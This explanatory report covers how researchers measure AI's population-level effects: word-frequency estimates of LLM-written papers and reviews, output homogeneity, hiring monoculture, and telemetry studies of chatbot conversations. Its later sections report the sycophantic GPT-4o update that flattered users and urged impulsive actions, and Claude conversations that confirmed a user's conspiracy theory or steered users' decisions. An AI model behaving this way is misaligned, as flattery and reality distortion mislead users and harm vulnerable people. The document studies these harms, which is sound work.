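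Splitting the results by group reveals the problem only if the hospital measures the right outcome. A check of the care-management score by race would have found nothing wrong if it compared predicted cost with actual cost. The hospital also needs enough patients. If it sees 40 people with the disease each year, four of them from the minority, the update causes it to miss less than one additional minority patient a year. To see the pattern, hospitals would have to pool their records, define the disease the same way, and record which software version examined each patient.

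## Machine-written text and sameness across users, 2021 to 2026

A scientist who pastes a chatbot's paragraph into a paper usually leaves no record of it, so researchers have to work out from the text how often this happens. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, run on large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn to write from huge collections of text. LLMs favour certain words, but people use those words too, and many documents mix both kinds of writing. Software that classifies single documents makes so many mistakes that OpenAI withdrew its own detector in 2023. Estimating the share of machine-written text in a large collection is much easier.

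### Counting machine-written reviews without finding them

Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, estimated this share for peer reviews, the reports in which scientists judge one another's papers. They treated the reviews as a mixture of two kinds of text. For any word,

observed frequency = (1 − α) × human frequency + α × AI frequency,

where α is the fraction of the text that an LLM wrote or substantially changed. The human frequency comes from reviews written before ChatGPT existed, and the AI frequency from reviews that the researchers ask an LLM to write. Only α is unknown.

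Suppose that "commendable" appears in 2 percent of human-written reviews and 20 percent of LLM-written ones, that "intricate" appears in 5 percent and 30 percent, and that the two words occur independently within each group. An analyst has 10,000 reviews, of which LLMs wrote 1,000. She cannot see the last column of the table.

| Words in the review | Share of human reviews | Share of AI reviews | Reviews observed | Of these, AI-written |
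|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 93.1% | 56% | 8,939 | 560 |
| "Commendable" only | 1.9% | 14% | 311 | 140 |
| "Intricate" only | 4.9% | 24% | 681 | 240 |
| Both | 0.1% | 6% | 69 | 60 |

"Commendable" appears in 380 reviews, or 3.8 percent. Solving 3.8 = 2(1 − α) + 20α gives α = 10 percent, and the 7.5 percent of reviews with "intricate" give the same answer. Real words never agree so neatly, so Liang and colleagues used *maximum likelihood*, which picks the α that makes the whole collection most probable. If P(x) is the probability that a human would produce the words in review x, and Q(x) the probability that an LLM would, the method maximises

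L(α) = Σ log[(1 − α)P(x) + αQ(x)],

with the sum running over all the reviews. Here the maximum is again at 10 percent, and in a collection of this size chance would rarely move it by more than 1.5 percentage points.

The same two words are nearly useless for judging a single review. If the analyst accused every reviewer who used either word, she would accuse 1,061 and be wrong about 621 of them. If she accused only those who used both, she would be wrong about 9 and miss 940 of the 1,000 AI reviews. The estimate avoids this problem because it depends only on how many more times each word appears than it would if humans had written all the reviews. Similarly, the 200 extra illnesses in the first section could be counted but not individually identified.

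Liang and colleagues used all adjectives instead of two, and analyzed sentences instead of whole reviews. When they tested the method on mixtures with a known AI share, its error was below 2.4 percentage points, while the best classifier they tried was off by as much as 11.2. They then applied the method to reviews from four AI conferences. The estimated share of AI-modified sentences rose from 1.6 to 10.6 percent at ICLR, from 1.9 to 9.1 percent at NeurIPS and from 2.4 to 6.5 percent at CoRL. The starting figures should have been close to zero, so they roughly indicate the method's error. The estimate was 16.9 percent at EMNLP, a language technology conference with no earlier reviews for comparison. Reviews for 15 journals in the Nature group showed no significant rise.

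These percentages include text that AI expanded from a reviewer's own notes into full paragraphs, so they do not mean that one reviewer in ten had AI write the whole review. Correcting grammar with ChatGPT barely changed the estimate. The estimates also depend on the prompts used to produce the AI samples. Two teams applied mixture models to computer-science abstracts from early 2024 and got 18 and 35 percent.

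### Excess words

Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) did not need AI samples for *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*. They borrowed a method from studies of excess mortality, which compared deaths during the Covid-19 pandemic with the number expected from earlier years. Using 15.1 million abstracts from the biomedical database PubMed, they calculated the share containing each word in 2021 and 2022 and extended that trend in a straight line to 2024. The excess was the gap between the actual share and this counterfactual.

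"Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected. "Potential" is a much commoner word, and its share of abstracts was 5.2 percentage points above the trend. At least 5.2 percent of abstracts must then have passed through an LLM, if LLMs caused the excess. The true share could be far higher, because

excess = share of abstracts processed × (AI frequency − human frequency),

and the bracket is always less than 1. If LLMs put "potential" in 60 percent of abstracts and humans in 40 percent, an excess of 5.2 points would mean that 26 percent of abstracts had been processed.

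To raise the lower bound, Kobak and colleagues counted abstracts that contained at least one word from a group. A group of 291 rarer words gave an excess of 13.6 percentage points, and a separate group of ten common words, including "crucial" and "insights", gave 13.4. They set the lower bound at 13.5 percent of 2024 abstracts, or about 200,000 papers a year. An earlier version, *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (2024), put the bound at 10 percent using data to June.

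Excess use of certain words does not by itself show what caused it. The pandemic also produced excess words, but almost all of them were about the pandemic itself, such as "lockdown". The 2024 excess consisted almost entirely of verbs, adjectives and other style words, such as "underscores", which a new disease would not explain. A more direct test is to give an LLM old texts and see what it changes. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) describes a study by Mak and Walasek of 4,820 student reports from 2016 to 2025, whose style shifted after ChatGPT's release. When the researchers had GPT rewrite reports from before the release, several of the same shifts appeared.

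*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) found that most changes in the style of papers for CHI, a conference on how people use computers, were under way before LLMs. For example, use of the passive voice fell by almost half between the 1980s and 2026, and authors' references to themselves roughly doubled. A simple comparison of 2021 with 2026 would attribute part of these longer-running changes to LLMs, which is why Kobak and colleagues measured the excess over a trend.

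### Nine papers in ten

The same research group has since produced much higher figures. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, studied the full text of 1.2 million biomedical papers from 2017 to 2025. They tightened the lower bound by noting that only papers that would otherwise have lacked a word can add to its excess. If q is the observed frequency and p the frequency expected from human writers, then

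share processed ≥ (q − p) / (1 − p).

For the word "these" in abstracts from December 2025, q was 0.50 and p was 0.33. The simple gap is 17 points, but the new bound is 0.17/0.67, or 25 percent. If the group of words is large enough, almost every LLM-edited paper will contain at least one of them, and the bound will be close to the true share. Holzwarth and colleagues used this approach to estimate that LLMs had touched 89 percent of papers by December 2025. Much of that use may have been light. For random 255-word passages, the estimate was 68 percent in discussion sections and 32 percent in methods sections.

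The weak point is p, which nobody can observe after 2022. To compare countries, Holzwarth and colleagues used a group of words, at least one of which appeared in 83 percent of papers in 2022 and 95 percent in 2025. If human writers had stayed at 83 percent, the formula gives 71 percent for LLM use in 2025. If they had drifted up to 88 percent on their own, it gives 58 percent. Such a drift is possible, because people seem to pick up words from LLMs, and there is some evidence of this in speech. Still, in a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, more than 70 percent of respondents said they used LLMs for help with writing, which makes a figure in this range believable.

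Writers can also push the estimate the other way by avoiding words that ChatGPT is known to overuse. Several papers identified such words in March and April 2024. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, tracked them in abstracts on arXiv, a site where scientists post papers before publication. "Delve" and "intricate" began to decline almost at once, while "significant", a more common word that attracts less suspicion, kept rising. Geng and Trotta argue that authors were deleting the words or choosing outputs without them, and that the decline started too early to be explained by a new OpenAI model released in May, as others had proposed. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) similarly suggests that authors are more likely to replace "delve" than "underscore", because "underscore" sounds properly academic.

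In the two-word example, suppose users delete half of the telltale words from their AI reviews. "Commendable" now appears in 2.8 percent of all reviews and "intricate" in 6 percent. An analyst who still used the old AI frequencies would estimate α at about 4 percent, although the true share is still 10 percent. Excess-word estimates shrink for the same reason. Such editing also makes differences between groups hard to interpret. Holzwarth and colleagues estimated LLM use in 2025 at 37 percent in mainly English-speaking countries and 72 percent elsewhere. Non-native speakers have more to gain from the help, but native speakers may also be better at spotting and removing the telltale words.

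These numbers measure exposure and are not evidence of harm. A researcher who uses an LLM to correct her English, for example, has probably improved her paper. Liang and colleagues declined to judge whether AI use in reviews was good or bad. Showing harm requires measuring an outcome, such as invented references, wrong conclusions or a loss of variety.

### Better stories that resemble one another

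Liang and colleagues made a first attempt to measure variety by identifying, for each paper, the review most similar to the others and the one least similar. The estimated AI share was higher among the most similar reviews. But reviewers who use ChatGPT might have written generic reviews without it, so this comparison cannot show that the tool caused the sameness.

*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, reports a randomised experiment in which about 300 people each wrote a very short story. Some worked alone, some could ask an LLM for one idea, and some could ask for up to five. Other people rated the stories without knowing which had involved AI. Stories by writers with access to AI ideas got higher ratings, and the gain was largest for the writers who scored lowest on a test of creativity.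 But those stories were more similar to one another than the stories people wrote alone, which a reader could not have noticed from any one story.

It is unclear how far Doshi and Hauser's result extends beyond very short stories that start from one model's ideas. In daily life, people write their own prompts, use different systems and discard suggestions. *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, by Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues, reports a larger experiment with a contrary result. Participants thought of new uses for everyday objects after seeing earlier ideas, some of which came from an LLM. A high proportion of AI ideas made the collection more varied but did not make individual ideas more creative. The results may differ partly because participants in this experiment saw AI ideas alongside other people's, whereas Doshi and Hauser's writers had AI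 ideas as their only outside source.

Using several AI systems would restore variety only if the systems differed. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 LLMs the same 100 open-ended requests and sampled 50 responses per request from each model. They converted each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the similarity between embeddings, where 1 means identical. In 79 percent of cases, one model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page about success. In the best-known example, 25 models wrote metaphors about time, and Jiang and colleagues reported that the answers fell into two groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver".

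Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, could not reproduce the two groups. In their own sample of 750 responses, about 80 percent used the river, 14 percent used the weaver, and the rest used many rarer metaphors. When they re-examined 2,150 responses supplied by Jiang and colleagues, 90 percent used the river and 3 percent used the weaver. Responses about time were also among the least varied across the 12 topics they tried.

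Their more important objection is that Jiang and colleagues compared responses to the same request with responses to unrelated requests, which have a similarity of about 0.1. Any two answers to the same question share a topic and a format. Schaeffer and colleagues found that even answers expressing plainly different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and that 20 to 32 percent of such pairs exceeded 0.8. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 61 percent of all same-request pairs exceeded 0.8, which is still two to three times the share, so part of the effect remains. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes the unrelated pairs as a guide to the scale and not as a matched baseline.

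Neither team measured how varied people's answers would be without LLMs, which is the comparison needed to tell whether LLMs reduce variety. Among responses that committed to a single metaphor, Schaeffer and colleagues found the river in 85 percent, so two people who each asked for one would both get a river 72 percent of the time. If half of all human writers would choose the river unaided, two of them would both choose it 25 percent of the time, and LLMs would be greatly reducing variety. If nine in ten would choose it, the figure would be 81 percent, and LLMs would not be reducing variety. The river is a very old metaphor, so many people might choose it unaided, but nobody knows how many. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that LLMs had written most of them.

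### Rejected everywhere

Sameness can do more damage when the output is a decision about a person. Suppose a million people each apply to the same three employers, whose screening systems each reject 10 percent of applicants. If the rejections are independent, 1,000 people (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of the million) are rejected by all three. If the systems reject the same people, 100,000 are. Each employer's own records would look the same in both cases, with 10 percent of applicants rejected.

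*Algorithmic monoculture* means that many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar algorithms. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that it can lead to worse decisions overall, even when the shared algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces. In an invented example, two firms each hire one of the same three candidates, one of whom is outstanding, and chance decides which firm picks first. Each firm's own interviewers rank her first 60 percent of the time, second 20 percent of the time and third 20 percent of the time. An algorithm ranks her first 70 percent of the time.

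If both firms rely on their own interviewers, the first has a 60 percent chance of hiring her. If it misses her, the second has a 70 percent chance of preferring her to the other remaining candidate. The chance that one of them hires her is therefore 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7, or 88 percent. If both firms use the algorithm, they hire its top two candidates, and she is among them 70 + 15 = 85 percent of the time. The second firm no longer corrects the first firm's mistakes. Yet each firm improves its own chance of hiring her by adopting the algorithm, whatever the other does.

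Kleinberg and Raghavan studied the quality of hiring. In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues studied the people who are rejected. They proposed that when systems share components, such as training data or an underlying model, more people will be rejected by every system. They also noted that this can happen without any shared algorithm. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) cites an argument by Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman that such exclusion is unfair to the people it affects even if the algorithm is accurate overall.

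In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), Connor Toups, Bommasani and colleagues looked for failures shared by commercial systems that classify text, images and speech. Some inputs were misclassified by every available system, and this happened more often than it would if the systems' errors were independent. Improving individual systems rarely reduced the number of such inputs.

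*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provided the first large body of evidence from real hiring. The study used records of 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022, all screened by one company, pymetrics. Applicants play online games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of thought, and one of pymetrics's 555 models decides whether to recommend them for the job. On average, the models rejected 42 percent of applications. If every position had rejected applicants independently at that rate, about 3 percent of people who applied to four positions would have been rejected from all four, but 10 percent were. Among people who applied to ten, 4 percent were rejected from all ten, also well above the rate that Bommasani and colleagues calculated from each position's own rejection rate.

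Pymetrics stored each applicant's game results and reused them for 330 days, so one bad session could count against her in every application Pymetrics screened during that time. A few dozen models also served more than one employer.

But independence is a hard standard to meet, because applicants differ. Suppose the three systems that each reject 10 percent of applicants share nothing. If each system rejects the weakest tenth of applicants 55 percent of the time and the rest 5 percent of the time, then all three systems reject 1.7 percent of applicants, 17 times the share expected if rejections were independent. This is another case of confounding, because the applicants' own suitability produces the pattern.

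Bommasani and colleagues offered two replies. In a simulation, they ran 939 applicants through 495 of the company's models and found that 52 models would have recommended even the least successful applicant, though some people were clearly much less likely to succeed than others. Applicants would have had to try 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

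They also analysed an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American firms, which did not share a single screening system. The proportion of applicants rejected by every firm they applied to was close to what independent decisions would produce. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the experimenters had made the CVs equally appealing apart from characteristics such as race, sex and age, so employers had little difference in quality to agree about. Firms judging real applicants would probably agree more, even without common software. A better test would put the same real applicants through several unrelated vendors' systems and see whether fewer were rejected everywhere.

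In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that monoculture raises the risk of being excluded everywhere. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 model of monoculture's harms. The hiring data show that the same people were rejected repeatedly, more often than chance would predict, but they do not yet show how many would have passed screening if employers had used different algorithms or human screeners.

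The same records contain a second pattern that individual checks would miss. American regulators normally suspect *adverse impact* when one group's selection rate is less than four fifths of the highest group's and the difference is too large to be due to chance. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths test. When Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately, about 11 percent showed adverse impact against Black applicants, and those positions received 26 percent of all applications from Black applicants. If pymetrics had recommended Black applicants to those positions at the same rate as the most successful group, another 11,513 applications would have gone forward. About 60 percent of applicants did not state their race, so the true number may be higher.

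An auditor can miss a disparity by checking the wrong outcome, as with the care-management score, or, in hiring, by combining data from too many employers. A 2021 New York City law requires bias audits of hiring algorithms, and the city's guidance allows an auditor to pool a vendor's data from several employers. An audit that pooled all of pymetrics' positions would have found no disparity to report.

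## Measuring chatbot conversations from the inside, 2024 to 2026

Researchers outside the AI companies had to estimate LLM use from its traces in published text. The companies have *telemetry*, the usage data a provider collects from its own system, which for a chatbot includes the conversations. Telemetry records exposure in far more detail than a survey can. But the conversations are private, and people send millions of messages a day, so no team could read them all.

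### Sorting a million conversations

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, built a system called Clio to find patterns in conversations without employees having to read them (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). An LLM first answers set questions about each conversation, such as what the user wanted done, and leaves out personal details. If a woman in Leeds asks how to fix the leaking tap in her kitchen, the answer might be "get advice on a plumbing repair". Clio turns each answer into an embedding and groups similar ones with a standard algorithm called k-means. K-means places a chosen number of centres among the embeddings, assigns each conversation to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. An LLM then reads a sample from each group and writes a title and short summary. Clio arranges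 the thousands of groups in a hierarchy, so an analyst can move from a broad group such as "writing assistance" to more specific ones.

Analysts see the titles, summaries and totals, but not the conversations. Clio discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and an LLM removes any group whose summary still includes private information. When Anthropic audited a run on 5,000 conversations, it found no private information in the final groups. But most of these protections depend on LLMs following instructions, so there is no mathematical guarantee of privacy. Outside researchers have since challenged the protections in *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper about extracting private information from Clio's output.

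To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues gave it 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they already knew. Clio put 94 percent of them in the right category, compared with 5 percent expected from random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so Anthropic could run Clio often.

Anthropic used Clio to find abuse that a reviewer of single conversations would have missed. In one large group of conversations, many accounts had asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but when staff investigated the accounts, they found a coordinated network and removed it. In another group, many accounts had used an identical, complicated prompt to start sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic doesn't normally remove an account for one such conversation, but it removed these because they were acting together. For such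 investigations, Anthropic switches off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and lets a small number of staff trace the results to individual accounts.

Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to look for mistakes in Anthropic's safety classifiers, the software that flags harmful conversations. For each group of conversations, they compared the share that the classifiers had flagged with an LLM's rating of how worrying the conversations were. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, but the exceptions revealed recurring mistakes. The classifiers often flagged people who wanted help with a CV, possibly because CVs are full of personal details, though a single wrongly flagged CV would have looked like an isolated error. They also often flagged Dungeons & Dragons players who asked about monsters' fighting strength, and they often missed sexually explicit text when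 the user had asked for a translation.

These cases were easier to detect than most population-level harms because staff could open the suspicious accounts and confirm what was happening. Analysts also have no expected figure to compare Clio's totals with. If Clio finds 5,000 conversations about loneliness, an analyst learns that lonely people use Claude, but not whether Claude has made anyone lonelier. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio cannot observe what people do after a conversation and is unsuited to finding rare events.

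### An update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Before a release, the company runs an *A/B test*, in which randomly chosen users get the new version and the others keep the current one. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, that one candidate, known internally as HH, did best. Users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back every day. The model also generally did well on the company's standard behaviour tests, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

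OpenAI says that a few of the staff who tried HH before its release felt it was "slightly off", but that nobody explicitly flagged *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them whatever the facts. But employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found HH too eager to validate users and had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, so the testers had only their impressions to set against the user data. The company relied on the user data and completed the release on Friday 25 April.

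Users immediately complained about absurd flattery. When one mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also been "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions" and reinforcing negative emotions. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided the update was a mistake. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about a day.

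OpenAI said that several changes had each looked beneficial on their own but had combined badly. One was a new training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believed that the changes had together weakened the main training signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It promised to treat faults in a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release even when the A/B test looked good, to add tests for sycophancy, to give more weight to testers' impressions, and sometimes to let volunteers try a version before release.

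The complaints came quickly because the flattery was obvious in single responses, but a milder form was harder to notice. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version OpenAI restored, known as GG, was also sycophantic, as the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had implied in a public post. GG had already been in use for about a month without OpenAI withdrawing it. In March, Altman and other executives had received a series of strange emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. These were in effect spontaneous reports, but OpenAI had no active surveillance for following them up. Its investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for psychological distress.

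### Why the experiment missed it

OpenAI's A/B test assigned users to the two versions at random, which prevented confounding, but it failed because it measured approval and frequency of use over a short period. A person who enjoys being told that her business plan is brilliant will press the thumbs-up button, and she may not find out that the plan was bad until she has spent her savings. Daily use is just as ambiguous, because people return both to tools they find useful and to tools they have become dependent on. In a statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) on its community forum, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and not fully considered how people's use changes over time.

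A company could measure a better outcome and still miss a slow harm. The harm from rofecoxib, for example, took 18 months to show up clearly in a trial. Rare harms are also hard to detect. Suppose an update raises the share of users in a mental health crisis from 7 to 8.4 in 10,000. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting the increase, the company would need more than 600,000 users in each group, even if it could identify every crisis correctly. OpenAI describes its A/B tests as involving a small number of users.

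A *long-term holdout group* would help detect slow effects. The company would keep some randomly chosen users on an old version for a year or more while everyone else received each update. This would also reveal changes that are too small to detect one at a time. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year before the rollback. Suppose 10 percent of users say they would rather confide in a chatbot than in a friend, and each of five updates adds 0.3 percentage points. In an A/B test with 10,000 people in each group, chance alone typically produces a difference of about 0.4 points, so all five updates would probably pass. After the fifth, 11.5 percent of users who received the updates would prefer the chatbot, compared with 10 percent of the holdout group, a gap more than three times what chance typically produces.

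Researchers would still have to ask users the question, because the thumbs buttons don't measure it. They would also have to keep in touch with people who had stopped using the chatbot. If an update drove contented users away and made lonely ones stay, a survey of the remaining users would make it look as if the update had caused loneliness. Users held back from updates would miss safety improvements as well as any harmful changes. And because everyone in the experiment uses some version of the chatbot, comparing the holdout group with other users can measure the effect of the updates but not the effect of having a chatbot at all.

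### Seven users in ten thousand

OpenAI began to search for distress among users, and its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gave its first estimates of how many showed signs of it. The last column below is based on 800 million weekly users, the figure used in The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*.

| What OpenAI looked for | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week |
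|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

For suicide, the share of messages includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan, which the share of users leaves out. OpenAI defined unhealthy emotional reliance as an exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. Some people fall into more than one category, so adding up the rows would count them twice.

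Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI might be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5 to 15 percent of the population may be prone to delusional thinking. That range describes how many people are vulnerable, while OpenAI estimated how many showed signs of an emergency in one week, so both could be right. A weekly figure also gives little idea of how many people are affected over a longer period. If the same people showed signs of suicidal planning every week, the yearly share would be 0.15 percent, but if they were different people each week, it would be nearly 8 percent.

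A more basic problem is that OpenAI gave no base rate. People have psychotic episodes and consider suicide whether or not they use a chatbot, as the company pointed out, and some of them will mention it to ChatGPT. The 560,000 could include people ChatGPT made worse, people it persuaded to see a doctor, and people it didn't affect. The figures also don't show whether distress among users was rising or falling. OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially as it revised its definitions and methods, and that future measurements might not be comparable. A lower figure in a later year could therefore reflect a narrower definition.

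OpenAI also estimated that its latest update to GPT-5, which had replaced GPT-4o as the default model, had reduced responses that fell short of the company's guidelines by 65 percent in conversations about severe mental health symptoms and by about 80 percent in those about emotional reliance. The guidelines are partly a matter of opinion, since the clinicians who rated responses agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time. These reductions concern only what the model wrote. Later clinical and survey research addressed whether users were better off.

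### More false alarms than cases

Estimates like OpenAI's depend on a classifier, and when an outcome is rare, even an excellent classifier produces mostly false alarms. A classifier's *sensitivity* is the share of real cases it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of people without the condition it does not flag. Suppose 0.07 percent of users are in a crisis, and the classifier has 90 percent sensitivity and 99.9 percent specificity. In a million users, the results would be as follows:

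| | In crisis | Not in crisis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 630 | 999 | 1,629 |
| Not flagged | 70 | 998,301 | 998,371 |
| Total | 700 | 999,300 | 1,000,000 |

Only 630 of the 1,629 flagged users, or 39 percent, are in a crisis. The classifier wrongly flags just one healthy user in a thousand, but there are more than 1,400 healthy users for every one in a crisis. An analyst who reported the flagged share as the prevalence would give a figure of 0.163 percent, over twice the true one.

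Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for this in 1978. The flagged share A consists of correct flags and false ones. If π is the true prevalence, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity, then

A = Se × π + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π),

and solving for π gives

π = (A + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

In the example this is (0.001629 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.999 − 1) = 0.0007, the correct answer. The same calculation recovered the share of AI-written reviews from the frequency of "commendable" in the previous section. That share was 10 percent, so a small error in how often humans use the word would have changed the estimate little, but at a prevalence of 0.07 percent, even a tiny error in specificity ruins it.

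| Specificity the analyst assumes (true value 99.9%) | Corrected prevalence |
|---|---|
| 99.95% | 0.126% |
| 99.9% | 0.070% |
| 99.85% | 0.014% |
| 99.8% | −0.041% |

An error of 0.05 percentage points in specificity can almost double the estimate or cut it by four fifths, and an error of 0.1 points can make it negative, which is impossible. Errors in sensitivity matter much less. Assuming 80 percent instead of 90 would give an estimate of 0.079 percent.

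Measuring specificity this precisely takes a lot of work. If clinicians read the conversations of 50,000 users who were not in a crisis, they would expect to find about 50 false alarms, but could easily find 36 or 64 by chance. The corrected prevalence estimate could then be anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.10 percent. They could instead read all the flagged conversations and discard the false alarms, but they would still need to know how many cases the classifier missed. With 70 missed cases among 998,371 unflagged users, they would have to check about 14,000 people to find one.

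OpenAI acknowledged the problem in a footnote, comparing its task to testing for a rare disease, but it did not publish its classifier's error rates or say whether it had corrected for them. If 0.07 percent is simply the share of users the classifier flagged, a specificity of 99.93 percent could have produced the whole figure even with no real cases, though some users certainly do have psychotic episodes. Missing half the real cases would push the estimate down instead, and outsiders cannot tell which error was larger.

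False alarms also distort trends. If the true prevalence in the example doubled to 0.14 percent, the flagged share would rise from 0.163 to 0.226 percent, an increase of only 39 percent. A new model might also write in a warmer style that the classifier more often mistakes for a sign of trouble. If this lowered the specificity from 99.9 to 99.85 percent, the flagged share would rise by almost a third even though the users had not changed.

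### False beliefs and borrowed judgement

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for a less obvious harm in 1,499,397 conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They wanted to know how often an AI assistant might lead people to believe things that are false, or to judge and act in ways that are not really their own. They distinguished three kinds of distortion:

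- *Reality distortion*: the conversation could give the user false beliefs, as when Claude confirmed a user's theory that relatives and intelligence services were conspiring against him.
- *Value judgement distortion*: the user hands moral judgements to the assistant, for example by asking whether her partner is a bad person and accepting the verdict.
- *Action distortion*: the user hands over decisions or actions that depend on personal values. Some people had Claude write their romantic messages and apparently sent them word for word.

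A small LLM first discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, which left 110,233. A more capable LLM then rated each one's potential for distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. These ratings don't establish that distortion occurred, because a transcript seldom shows what a user's values are or what she did next. For example, a user who asks Claude to write a difficult letter to her brother may get exactly the letter she wanted to send.

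Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for each of the other two kinds of distortion was rarer, but still appeared in more than one in 10,000. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion, if it resembled Claude. Moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1 percent of those about software, which made up about 40 percent of use.

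The 0.076 percent figure is not comparable to OpenAI's 0.07 percent. OpenAI counted users and looked for signs of illness, while Sharma and colleagues counted conversations and looked mainly at how Claude and the user interacted. If every Claude user had ten conversations a week, the share of users involved in severe reality distortion that week could range from 0.076 percent, if it occurred in all ten of each affected user's conversations, to 0.76 percent, if it occurred in only one.

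Classifier error is also a serious concern. The 0.076 percent corresponds to about 1,140 conversations. If the LLMs wrongly rated one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, about 750 of those would be false alarms. Sharma and colleagues compared the main LLM's ratings with a person's on 50 conversations. The two ratings were the same in 74 percent of them and within one level in 96 percent. This is decent agreement for such a subjective task, but a sample of 50 is too small to detect an error that happens once in 2,000 conversations. The researchers found some mistakes when they grouped the results. For example, a search for users who treated Claude as their master also picked up users who made Claude call them master. The researchers caution against treating their rates as precise.

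Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048 percent of conversations, the user seemed to have adopted a false belief and often to have acted on it, for instance by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. In 0.018 percent, the user expressed regret about something done on Claude's advice, for instance by saying "it wasn't me" about a message Claude had drafted. The researchers regard these figures as probable lower bounds, since most people who regret following advice won't return to the same conversation to report it. That is reasonable if false alarms are rare, but they had only a handful of real examples on which to check these classifiers.

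### Higher ratings and an unexplained rise

Sharma and colleagues examined 563,612 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between October 2024 and November 2025. About 80 percent of all ratings were positive. The share was higher for conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions. This held across subjects, so the cause is not merely that people rate personal advice more kindly than computer code. Conversations in which the user had apparently adopted a false belief also received a higher share of positive ratings than average, while those in which the user regretted an action received a much lower share. People evidently rate a conversation poorly when they notice the harm, but someone who has come to believe in a conspiracy doesn't notice it, because she thinks Claude has helped her see the truth.

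OpenAI's A/B test has the same weakness, because an approval score can rise as a result of the conversations that do damage. It is less clear how far such approval shapes the models. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 test prompts, had Claude produce up to 32 responses to each, and selected the best according to a *preference model*, software trained to predict which responses people would favour. Anthropic had trained this one to reward honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness. Selecting by its scores did little to change the share of distorting responses.

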